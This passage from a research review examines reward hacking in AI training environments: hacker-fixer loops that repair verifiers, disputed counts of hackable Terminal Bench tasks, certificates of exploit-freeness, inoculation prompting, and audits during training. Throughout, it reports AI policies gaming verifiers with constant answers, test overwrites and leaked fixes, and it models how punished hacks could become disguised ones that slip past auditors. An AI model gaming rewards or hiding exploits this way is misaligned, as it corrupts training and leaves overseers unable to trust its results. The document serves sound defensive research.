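4. The solver attempts the task honestly against the new verifier. If it passes, the loop keeps the edit. Otherwise the loop undoes the edit and tells the fixer what went wrong.
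5. The hacker attacks the new verifier, and the cycle repeats up to a fixed number of rounds.

In the main version, the hacker could read the verifier, and repairs could carry over between tasks that shared software. The agents in the loop ran on Gemini 3 Flash, a fairly weak model. Zhong and colleagues then tested the repaired verifiers with stronger models that could not read them, to see whether a weaker model with more information could protect an environment against a stronger one.

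The repairs appeared to work on KernelBench, where a model has to write fast programs for graphics chips. Given descriptions of 15 publicly known exploits, Gemini 3.1 Pro produced 133 attacks. Before the repairs, 62% of these succeeded, and from the eighth round on, none did. The success rate of attacks made without hints fell from 76% to 0% for the same model and from 61% to 0% for Claude Opus 4.7.

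The 0% applies only to a fixed set of attacks. Zhong and colleagues collected them once and scored the same submissions against each version of the verifier, so the attackers could not adapt to the repairs. The hacker inside the loop was still finding new exploits when the run ended, long after the measured rate had reached zero.

In another version of the experiment, the hacker couldn't read the verifier and the tasks didn't share repairs. The loop stopped after two rounds because the hacker could find no more exploits, and it labelled the task robust. Claude Opus 4.7's unhinted attacks still succeeded 61% of the time, exactly as often as before the repairs.

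The repaired KernelBench verifier also rejected every honest solution from both test models. The repairs had blocked a common programming feature, which went unnoticed because this experiment used a fixed reference solution in place of the solver, and that solution didn't use the feature. After the researchers relaxed two of the defences, 98% of Gemini's honest solutions and 92% of Claude's passed, and the recorded attacks still failed.

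Terminal Bench was harder to repair. On 77 tasks, the success rate fell from 39% to 17% for Gemini 3.1 Pro's unhinted attacks and from 50% to 39% for attacks based on known exploits. The share of honest attempts that passed also fell, from 76% to 65%. Some tasks can't be repaired by changing the verifier. One requires the model to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, but inside the sandbox the result looks the same as an ordinary deletion.

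### Separating the verifier

Zeng and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, improved the method later in 2026. Before the loop begins, they move the verifier into a separate sandbox. They run a correct solution once, note which files it creates or changes, and then copy only files of that kind across for grading. This stops the policy from tampering with the verifier or the tools it runs on, but the policy can still put misleading work in the files that are copied.

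The loop then runs for up to 15 rounds, with stricter checks on each repair. A reviewer looks for repairs that change the task, all known honest solutions must still pass, and a solver that has not seen those solutions must also solve the task. The table breaks down results on the 102 Terminal Bench tasks by stage for Claude Opus 5, a much stronger model than the one in the loop.

| State of the environments | Attacks that succeed without reading the verifier | Attacks that succeed after reading it | Honest attempts that pass |
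|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.9% | 99.3% | 93.1% |
| Verifier separated | 30.1% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| After 2 rounds | 18.3% | 76.8% | 92.8% |
| After 5 rounds | 13.1% | 72.9% | 91.8% |
| After 10 rounds | 12.7% | 67.0% | 91.5% |
| After 15 rounds | 12.1% | 63.1% | 91.2% |

Separation accounted for much of the reduction in successful attacks by attackers that couldn't read the verifier, and it didn't hinder honest solvers. The loop then more than halved the remaining rate of successful attacks. The models cost about $1.45 per task, far less than 50 minutes of an engineer's time.

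Most of the repaired environments still had exploits. As the second column shows, Opus 5 could hack 73 of the 102 repaired tasks at least once in three attempts if it had read the verifier. The rate in the first column barely moved after the fifth round because the attacker without the code had stopped finding exploits, not because the exploits were running out.

The successes behind the 12.1% were also unevenly spread across tasks. Opus 5 made three attempts at each task without the code and succeeded at least once on 18 of them. On those 18, it succeeded in about 37 of 54 attempts, or 69%. So after the repairs, Opus 5 failed all three attempts on most tasks, but a few tasks were still easy to exploit. A policy that tried one of those few would probably find an exploit in its first group of attempts if it searched as Opus 5 did.

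The gap between attackers with and without the verifier's code is even clearer on KernelBench. Zeng and colleagues ran new attacks on 53 repaired tasks, which answers the complaint that the earlier attacks were recordings. Without the code, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, and Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in 1.9% of attempts. With it, Opus 5 succeeded in 81% of attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol in 63% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 44%.

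A policy in training initially resembles the attacker without the code, so the lower rates are more relevant for predicting what it will do at first. But a policy learns about the verifier from its rewards. Neither team trained a policy on its repaired environments, so it is unknown how quickly a policy would come to resemble the attacker with the code.

### Thirteen hackable tasks, or 47?

The two papers on hacker-fixer loops give different counts of hackable tasks among the 89 in Terminal Bench 2.0. Zhong and colleagues count 13, while Zeng and colleagues count 47. A third paper, by Bercovich and colleagues, counts 14. All three seem to describe the same audit, because they report the same five collections, the same three attacking models and the same total of 3,632 successful hacks.

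The total number of hackable environments also rose, from 323 in Zhong and colleagues' paper to 409 in the later one. Both papers report 238 in SETA, a large set of automatically generated tasks. The whole increase therefore comes from the versions of Terminal Bench and related collections, where the count doubled from 85 to 171.

Double counting can't explain this, because Bercovich and colleagues' figures for this group add up to only 107 even when tasks that appear in more than one collection are counted each time. A looser definition of a hack should have raised the number of hacks as well as the number of environments, but the number of hacks stayed the same. The later total also exceeds the 395 tasks that looked hackable before Bercovich and colleagues confirmed any. None of the papers explains the change.

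The lower count is safer to use, because Bercovich and colleagues published the hacks behind it. But both counts are out of date as descriptions of what current models can do. In Zeng and colleagues' tests, Opus 5 hacked 89 of 102 unrepaired Terminal Bench tasks within three attempts, without reading the verifier.

### An attacker that ran out of exploits

Two reports from 2026 describe environments that were audited and then used in a full training run. Xiaomi's technical report *MiMo-V2.6* describes the more thorough audit. In early experiments, Xiaomi's models had often cheated on programming tasks by finding the published fix, for example in a newer release of the same software. Xiaomi therefore removed leftover files and later project history from the environments and cut off network access.

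They then ran an attacking agent that knew about the earlier exploits and also looked for new ones. It found many that the developers had never seen a policy use and that their clean-up had not covered. They repeatedly fixed what the agent found and ran it again, until it could not find a working exploit in any of the environments.

The developers audited rollouts throughout training, and a grading agent set the reward to zero whenever it confirmed that a programming solution relied on a leaked or outside answer. Confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of rollouts.

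That is a low rate, and the screening probably helped, although Xiaomi didn't train a comparison model on unscreened environments. But it could still mean many hacks, because each training step used 25,088 rollouts. A 2% rate would be about 500 hacks per step and 15,000 over 30 steps. The actual number may have been much lower, since 2% is a ceiling.

The number of confirmed hacks can also be too low, because graders miss some. Bercovich and colleagues tested how well a model could recognise the hacks in their collection. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of honest attempts, the model caught 82% of the hacks when it could read the attacker's reasoning, but 44% when it saw only the actions. If Xiaomi's grader also caught 44%, a confirmed rate of 2% would mean a true rate of about 4.5%.

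Other developers also keep looking for exploits after the clean-up. *IQuest-Q1* (2026), a report on an open model for command-line work, describes how the model's developers check rollouts for cheating and write new rules to block the cheating they find.

### What 305 fixes were for

After a first audit, Zarov and colleagues merged 305 fixes during the Avalon-M1 run, covering both exploits and ordinary faults. They sorted the problems by type and counted the environments that needed at least one fix for each type, so an environment can appear in several rows.

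| Problem | Environments |
|---|---|
| **Reward hacks** | |
| Feedback revealed answers, grading criteria or the names of hidden tests | 60 |
| One constant or trivial answer earned much of the score | 16 |
| The policy passed off existing software as its own work | 15 |
| The policy could recover the solution, or alter files that the grader trusted | 14 |
| The reward favoured the wrong behaviour, such as making more tool calls | 11 |
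| The policy stored answers to the visible test cases | 2 |
| **Ordinary faults** | |
| Crashes, time-outs and memory limits | 49 |
| The environment graded repeated submissions again | 48 |
| Wrong grading or impossible tasks | 34 |
| Agents working in parallel interfered with each other | 24 |
| Invalid input ended the attempt | 24 |
| Checks blocked honest work, or results were hidden | 23 |
| Failures of a model used as grader | 11 |
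| Badly prepared lists of tasks | 3 |

The reward hacks make up 118 of the 334 entries, a little over a third. Because the rows overlap, we can't tell exactly how many environments had a reward hack, but at least 60 of 147 (41%) did. The largest group is leaks, which needed fixing whether or not the policy had used them.

The first audit was only partly at fault, since some environments were added to the run later. But some of these exploits would have been easy to find in advance. In one environment, the policy had to build an interpreter, a program that runs other programs, and could get 75% of the best honest score by printing an error message every time. Of 225 attempts, 53 ended with exactly that score. In another, where the task was to write graphics software, 93% of one group of visible tests counted a failure as the correct result, so software that always failed did well on them.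 An auditor could have exposed both problems in minutes by submitting a constant answer. Zarov and colleagues now recommend checking that constant, empty and do-nothing answers score close to zero.

Other exploits took ingenuity, such as the table of stored compiler results. To find that one in advance, an auditor would have had to build a working exploit that got around the developers' defence against stored answers, and that work would have covered only one environment out of 147.

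## What can be certified before training begins

A developer who wants an advance certificate can choose among four claims, which need very different evidence.

### Four kinds of certificate

The strongest claim an auditor could certify is that an environment has no exploits. This requires a proof that covers every behaviour the policy could produce, and agreement that meeting the specification amounts to doing the task. Both are realistic only for formal tasks, such as proving a given theorem. Even a tiny environment can be hard to certify. If the policy answers a multiple-choice question with one of four letters, an auditor can check all four answers in a second. But a policy that guesses earns the reward a quarter of the time, and whether that is an exploit depends on whether the task was to give the right letter or to work it out.

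A more modest certificate covers one listed class of exploit that the environment's design rules out. For example, a developer might certify that the policy can't change the verifier, because the verifier runs in a separate sandbox and receives only the finished files. The evidence would be a description of the design, a proof if there is one, and tests of the assumptions. Such a certificate covers every attack in that class, including those nobody has thought of, but no other classes. No sandbox can prevent the most common kind of hack in *Terminal Wrench*, which is work that passes every test but does nothing useful.

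The third kind of certificate is a claim that a named attacker with a stated budget had found no exploits by a stated date. The evidence is the record of the search. This certificate is the easiest to support, and finding an exploit later doesn't make it false, because it describes only the search. Readers have to judge for themselves what the search implies about the environment.

The fourth kind bounds how often a policy earns reward through an exploit. For example, a developer might certify with 95% confidence that a particular policy does so in at most 3 of every 100,000 rollouts. To establish this, reviewers who can recognise an exploit check a random sample of that policy's rollouts. The bound no longer applies once training changes the policy.

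### A sample certificate

Here is an invented certificate of the third kind for a small set of coding environments.

| What the developer certifies | What this leaves open |
|---|---|
| **Environments:** ten environments with 1,000 tasks, identified by a digital fingerprint of their files | Any later version, including one that differs only by a fix |
| **Attacker:** Claude Opus 5.5, told to earn the reward without doing the task | Stronger or merely different attackers, and wrong solutions that pass by accident |
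| **Access:** the verifier's code, the tests and the correct solutions | Exploits that a policy would learn from thousands of rewards, which this attacker never received |
| **Budget:** 20 attempts at each task, up to two hours each | Exploits that take more attempts. The search would miss an exploit that works in 5% of attempts 36% of the time |
| **Definition:** an exploit is a submission that passes the verifier but that two reviewers agree doesn't do the task | Faults that the reviewers overlook, and tasks that they misunderstand |
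| **Control:** the attacker found 18 of 20 exploits that the developer had planted | Exploits unlike the planted ones. Even for similar ones, the true detection rate could be as low as about 72% |
| **Result:** no exploits found as of 1 December 2026 | Models and techniques that appear later |

Developers are more likely to leave out the control than any other line. Without it, a reader can't tell whether the environment was clean or the attacker was weak. A careful developer would also add an expiry condition, such as the release of a model that breaks environments that Opus 5.5 failed to break.

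### Grading products by the attacks they resist

Security evaluators already issue certificates that resemble this one. Since about 2000, independent laboratories have evaluated smartcards, operating systems and other products for their makers under Common Criteria, an international standard. The standard's current manual, *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022), grades a product by the "attack potential" it can resist, a measure of what an attacker needs to carry out an attack.

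The evaluator adds up points for five things:

- time, from 0 points for a day or less to 19 for more than six months
- expertise, from 0 for a layperson to 8 for experts in several fields
- inside knowledge of the product, from 0 to 11
- access to the product, from 0 to 10
- equipment, from 0 to 9

A product fails a level if any attack that scores below the level's threshold succeeds.

| Level | Attacker the product must resist | Threshold | How the evaluator looks for weaknesses |
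|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic | 10 | Searches public information |
| 2 | Basic | 10 | Also analyses the product, without a set plan |
| 3 | Enhanced-basic | 14 | Concentrates on areas that caused concern |
| 4 | Moderate | 20 | Follows a plan that covers all the design evidence |
| 5 | High | 25 | Same as level 4, against a stronger attacker |

The manual explicitly allows a product to pass level 4 with a known weakness if exploiting it is rated at 20 points or more. Even level 5 allows weaknesses rated at 25 or more.

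Many training environments would score poorly on this scale. For example, a proficient programmer (3 points) with restricted knowledge of the tests (3 points) could write the special-case patch for the Django task in less than a day, with unrestricted access and ordinary equipment. The time, access and equipment add no points, so the total is 6 and the environment would fail every level.

A grade can also go out of date. Suppose an attack takes experts in several fields (8 points), three months (10 points) and some restricted information (3 points). The total is 21 points, which is acceptable at level 4. If an AI model later lets a layperson carry out the same attack in a day, the score drops to 3, and the unchanged product fails every level.

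Certified products have also turned out to have serious flaws. *EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) describes one in Infineon security chips, which store secret keys and are supposed to protect them even from someone holding the device. But one step in producing a digital signature took slightly different amounts of time depending on secret numbers. Roche recorded a chip's electromagnetic emissions for a few minutes, computed the key from them, and could then have cloned the YubiKey login token that contained the chip. The flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years, through about 80 evaluations at the highest levels.

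Those 80 searches were probably far from independent, since evaluators learn from the same literature. Roche quotes an earlier paper in which the underlying algorithm was considered safe in a similar use because nobody had published an attack of this kind on it.

The certificates may have been accurate by their own criteria. On the general scale, more than six months of work by an expert scores 25, which is beyond what level 5 covers, and Roche's project lasted two years with long pauses. Smartcard evaluators use an adapted version of the scale, as in ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2025), a document for the European Union's certification scheme. Even accurate certificates would give a token's owner little reassurance, because anyone who repeats the attack can skip most of those two years.

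*sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) analysed the public records of more than 5,000 Common Criteria certificates. An evaluation can take years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, yet researchers have found critical flaws in products certified at high levels, including several that let an attacker recover private keys. But Janovsky and colleagues found that some of the standard's requirements were associated with fewer and less severe vulnerabilities. This suggests that evaluation does some good, although makers who accept demanding requirements may simply be more careful.

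A certificate also depends on the conditions it assumes. Janovsky and colleagues mention a certified version of Windows whose evaluation assumed well-managed, non-hostile users. A certificate for a training environment would be similarly limited if it assumed a policy that never looks for exploits.

### A 1% doubt, 147 times over

Developers train on many environments at once, so small doubts about each one add up. Suppose an audit has cleared all 147 environments in a run the size of Avalon-M1's, and each independently has a 1% chance of containing an exploit that the audit missed. The chance that all of them are clean is

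0.99^147 ≈ 0.23

There is a 77% chance that at least one environment has an exploit, and the expected number with exploits is about 1.5. To be 95% confident that none has an exploit, the developer would have to reduce the estimated chance of an exploit in each environment to about 1 in 2,900.

Even a claim that fewer than 1% of an audit's clean verdicts are wrong would be hard to justify. By the rule of three, it would require re-examining 300 cleared environments with a much better method and finding no exploits. In Rajan's audit, a third of the stronger attacker's clean results were wrong. At that error rate, a set of ten cleared tasks would have less than a 2% chance of being free of exploits.

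The doubts may not be independent. If all 147 environments use the same sandbox and the only doubt is about the sandbox, the chance that they are all clean is 99%, but a flaw in it would affect every one of them. Sharing well-tested parts is still a good way to make a certificate for the whole set more credible, because the developer can concentrate the search for flaws on those parts.

### Does the tie have to be exact?

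One reason to certify that an environment has no exploits is that a model that games its training should then score no higher than one that simply does the task. How certain the developer needs to be depends on how closely the two scores must match.

On a strict reading, a single exploit breaks the argument. This reading suits anyone who thinks that any lasting advantage eventually decides which model training produces, or that one rewarded exploit can teach a policy to look for others. For them, Dijkstra's point is decisive, because the argument needs zero exploits and no amount of testing can establish that. Only the first kind of certificate would be enough, and nobody knows how to support one for an ordinary coding environment.

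On a looser reading, the gamer's advantage only has to be smaller than its disadvantages. Carlsmith thinks that schemers pay a price in performance for their extra reasoning, and that developers could raise this price, for example by putting models under more time pressure. If the price is *c*, the looser argument requires

h × r × (1 − d) × (1 − p) < c

Here *h* is the share of tasks that are hackable, *r* the chance that the gamer finds the exploit in a hackable task, *d* the chance that someone catches the exploit and cancels the reward before the next update, and *p* the share of tasks that both models can solve properly. With the earlier figures of 10% for *h* and 60% for *p*, the gamer's advantage is at most four percentage points. If the gamer finds one exploit in five and monitors catch 44% of those it finds, the advantage falls to about 0.45 points. A loss of half a point would then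 be enough to cancel it.

Testing can provide evidence about *h*, *r* and *d*, so the second, third and fourth kinds of certificate all help here. Statisticians of software reliability and most security practitioners would probably accept this reading, since they are used to managing flaws they can't eliminate. The AI safety research group Redwood Research also accepts it, in effect, in *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*. Redwood considers it infeasible to make training signals always match what developers want, but still thinks better signals are worth a lot of effort.

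The looser argument has two weak points. Nobody has measured *c*, and *r* tends to rise during training because each rewarded exploit makes the next more likely. The disadvantage may also be close to zero for some gamers. Redwood Research uses the term "fitness-seekers" for models that aim to do well in training and evaluation for its own sake. These models don't need to work out how a high score would serve a distant goal, so they avoid most of the extra reasoning that Carlsmith expects to slow schemers down.

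### Making hacking less harmful

Another response is to accept that some exploits will get through and try to make training safe anyway. The main evidence that this can work comes from Anthropic's 2025 study of reward hacking in its production training, by MacDiarmid and colleagues. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) summarises its results. Models that learned to hack became misaligned more broadly. Ordinary safety training on chat-like prompts then reduced misalignment to zero on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests where the model worked as an agent.

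Changing the training instructions worked much better. The researchers told the model during training that reward hacking was acceptable, then tested it without that instruction. This technique, called inoculation prompting, reduced the broader misalignment by 75% to 90%, and Anthropic has started using it to train its Claude models. The proposed explanation is that models learn from human text to associate cheating with bad character. If the instructions permit hacking, a model can hack without becoming untrustworthy in general.

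Inoculation also changes the reward-tie argument. A model that only follows instructions normally earns less reward than the gamer on hackable tasks. If the instructions permit or request hacking, the obedient model can use the same exploits and earn the same reward. The developer then doesn't need a certificate to get a tie, even in an environment full of exploits.

Redwood Research recommends inoculation but worries that it could encourage scheming. Developers use inoculation to let a model earn reward by hacking without changing its underlying motives. A scheming model also does whatever training rewards in order to protect its motives, and inoculation might make a model more likely to think of this strategy.

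Another objection, from Dubiński and colleagues, is that inoculation may hide misalignment rather than prevent it. They trained GPT-4.1 to write insecure code under the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant." Without any such instruction, the trained model mostly behaved well in tests. But harmless instructions, such as one telling it to be direct and honest, could bring out misaligned answers on topics unrelated to code. The same instructions did not have this effect on the original model.

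Anthropic's method differs from this in two ways that seem to help. First, its models learned from their own attempts, while the insecure code came from an existing data set. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions. When they later repeated the training instruction, the model gave misaligned answers 21.6% of the time if the training answers came from another model, and 11.6% if they were its own. Second, Anthropic's models reasoned before they answered. In a similar experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate was 3.1% when the training answers included their reasoning and 18.4% when they didn't. None of these experiments used reinforcement learning, so it is unclear how much hidden misalignment remains in models trained Anthropic's way.

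The same paper has bad news for the looser reading of the tie argument, which treats rare exploits as tolerable. Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. When the code made up 20% of the data, fewer than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers to standard test questions were misaligned. When the researchers asked for the answers in a format that resembled code, 22.3% were. Some misalignment appeared even when only 5% of the data was insecure code. If reward hacking works in the same way, a few hackable environments in a large, clean mixture could produce a model that passes general tests and misbehaves on work that resembles those environments. (They think hacking is less harmful in itself than the behaviour they trained, so the effect may be weaker.)

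### Paying the policy to report exploits

Developers could also use the policy to help find exploits. One proposal lets the policy report that a task is hackable, and gives a slightly higher reward for a correct report than for passing, say 1.1 instead of 1. As evidence, the policy describes the exploit and submits two nearly identical solutions. Both should obviously fail, but the one that contains the exploit passes. A panel of AI judges checks the report, a human expert confirms it, and the developers fix the environment or withdraw it. They also mix in tasks that they believe to be secure, to catch false reports, and tasks with known exploits, to catch a policy that uses them without reporting them.

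Having the policy report exploits is attractive because the search for them grows with the policy's abilities, whereas an audit before training depends on what the attacker available at the time can find. Checking a report should also be much easier than finding the exploit.

The bonus alone does little to discourage hacking, though. Suppose that in a group of eight attempts, one reports the exploit, one uses it and six fail. With the usual formula, the report's advantage is +1.84 and the exploit's is +1.62, so training reinforces both. If the developers use the report to find the attempt that used the exploit and cancel its reward, the advantages become +2.65 and −0.38, so training now discourages the exploit. The proposal therefore works much better if someone checks the report before the next update.

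The proposal faces several other objections. The policy gets practice at finding exploits, a skill that it or a malicious user could later use for other purposes. It might learn to fool the judges, and then the bonus would itself reward an exploit. A schemer could report only the exploits that auditors would have found anyway. Even an honest policy can't report an exploit it doesn't notice, such as a wrong patch that it believes is correct. The proposal was put forward as plausible but untested.

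### Auditing during the run

The developers of Avalon-M1 and MiMo-V2.6 kept auditing after training began, so they could examine what the current policy did. Redwood Research favors extending auditing into deployment, because a model's motives may change as it works and as copies of it share information.

There is some evidence that intervening during training can make up for a flawed environment. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* tested a small model, Qwen3-4B, that could overwrite the tests in a coding environment or earn part of its reward through flattery in a medical one. It compared inoculation with two ways of acting against detected hacks. The best interventions produced models that performed about as well as those trained without the exploit, with no significant increase in hacking. However, results varied between runs, and imperfect monitoring remained a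 problem.

The most serious objection is that punishing the hacks auditors catch may teach the policy to hide them. Suppose auditors catch 90% of open hacks but only 10% of disguised ones, and that 1% of hacks are disguised at first. If each round of training keeps only the hacks auditors missed, the disguised share rises to 8% after one round, 45% after two and 88% after three. Auditors would see fewer hacks each round and might conclude that the problem was going away. Redwood Research fears a similar effect on motives, in which repeated correction favours models patient enough to misbehave only when nobody is likely to notice.

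Developers can reduce this pressure by repairing the environment when auditors find an exploit, which removes the reward for using it, whether openly or in disguise. Developers can also use a separate auditor whose findings never affect the reward, so that training can't directly teach the policy to evade it. Neither measure helps with exploits that no auditor recognises.

Certification might still be practical for a small part of training. Redwood Research suggests adding a modest amount of reinforcement learning without inoculation, in environments where developers are as confident as possible in the reward. If a developer selected ten environments for this and reduced the chance of an exploit in each to 1%, there would be a 90% chance that all ten were free of exploits, compared with 23% for the full set of 147 at the same 1%.
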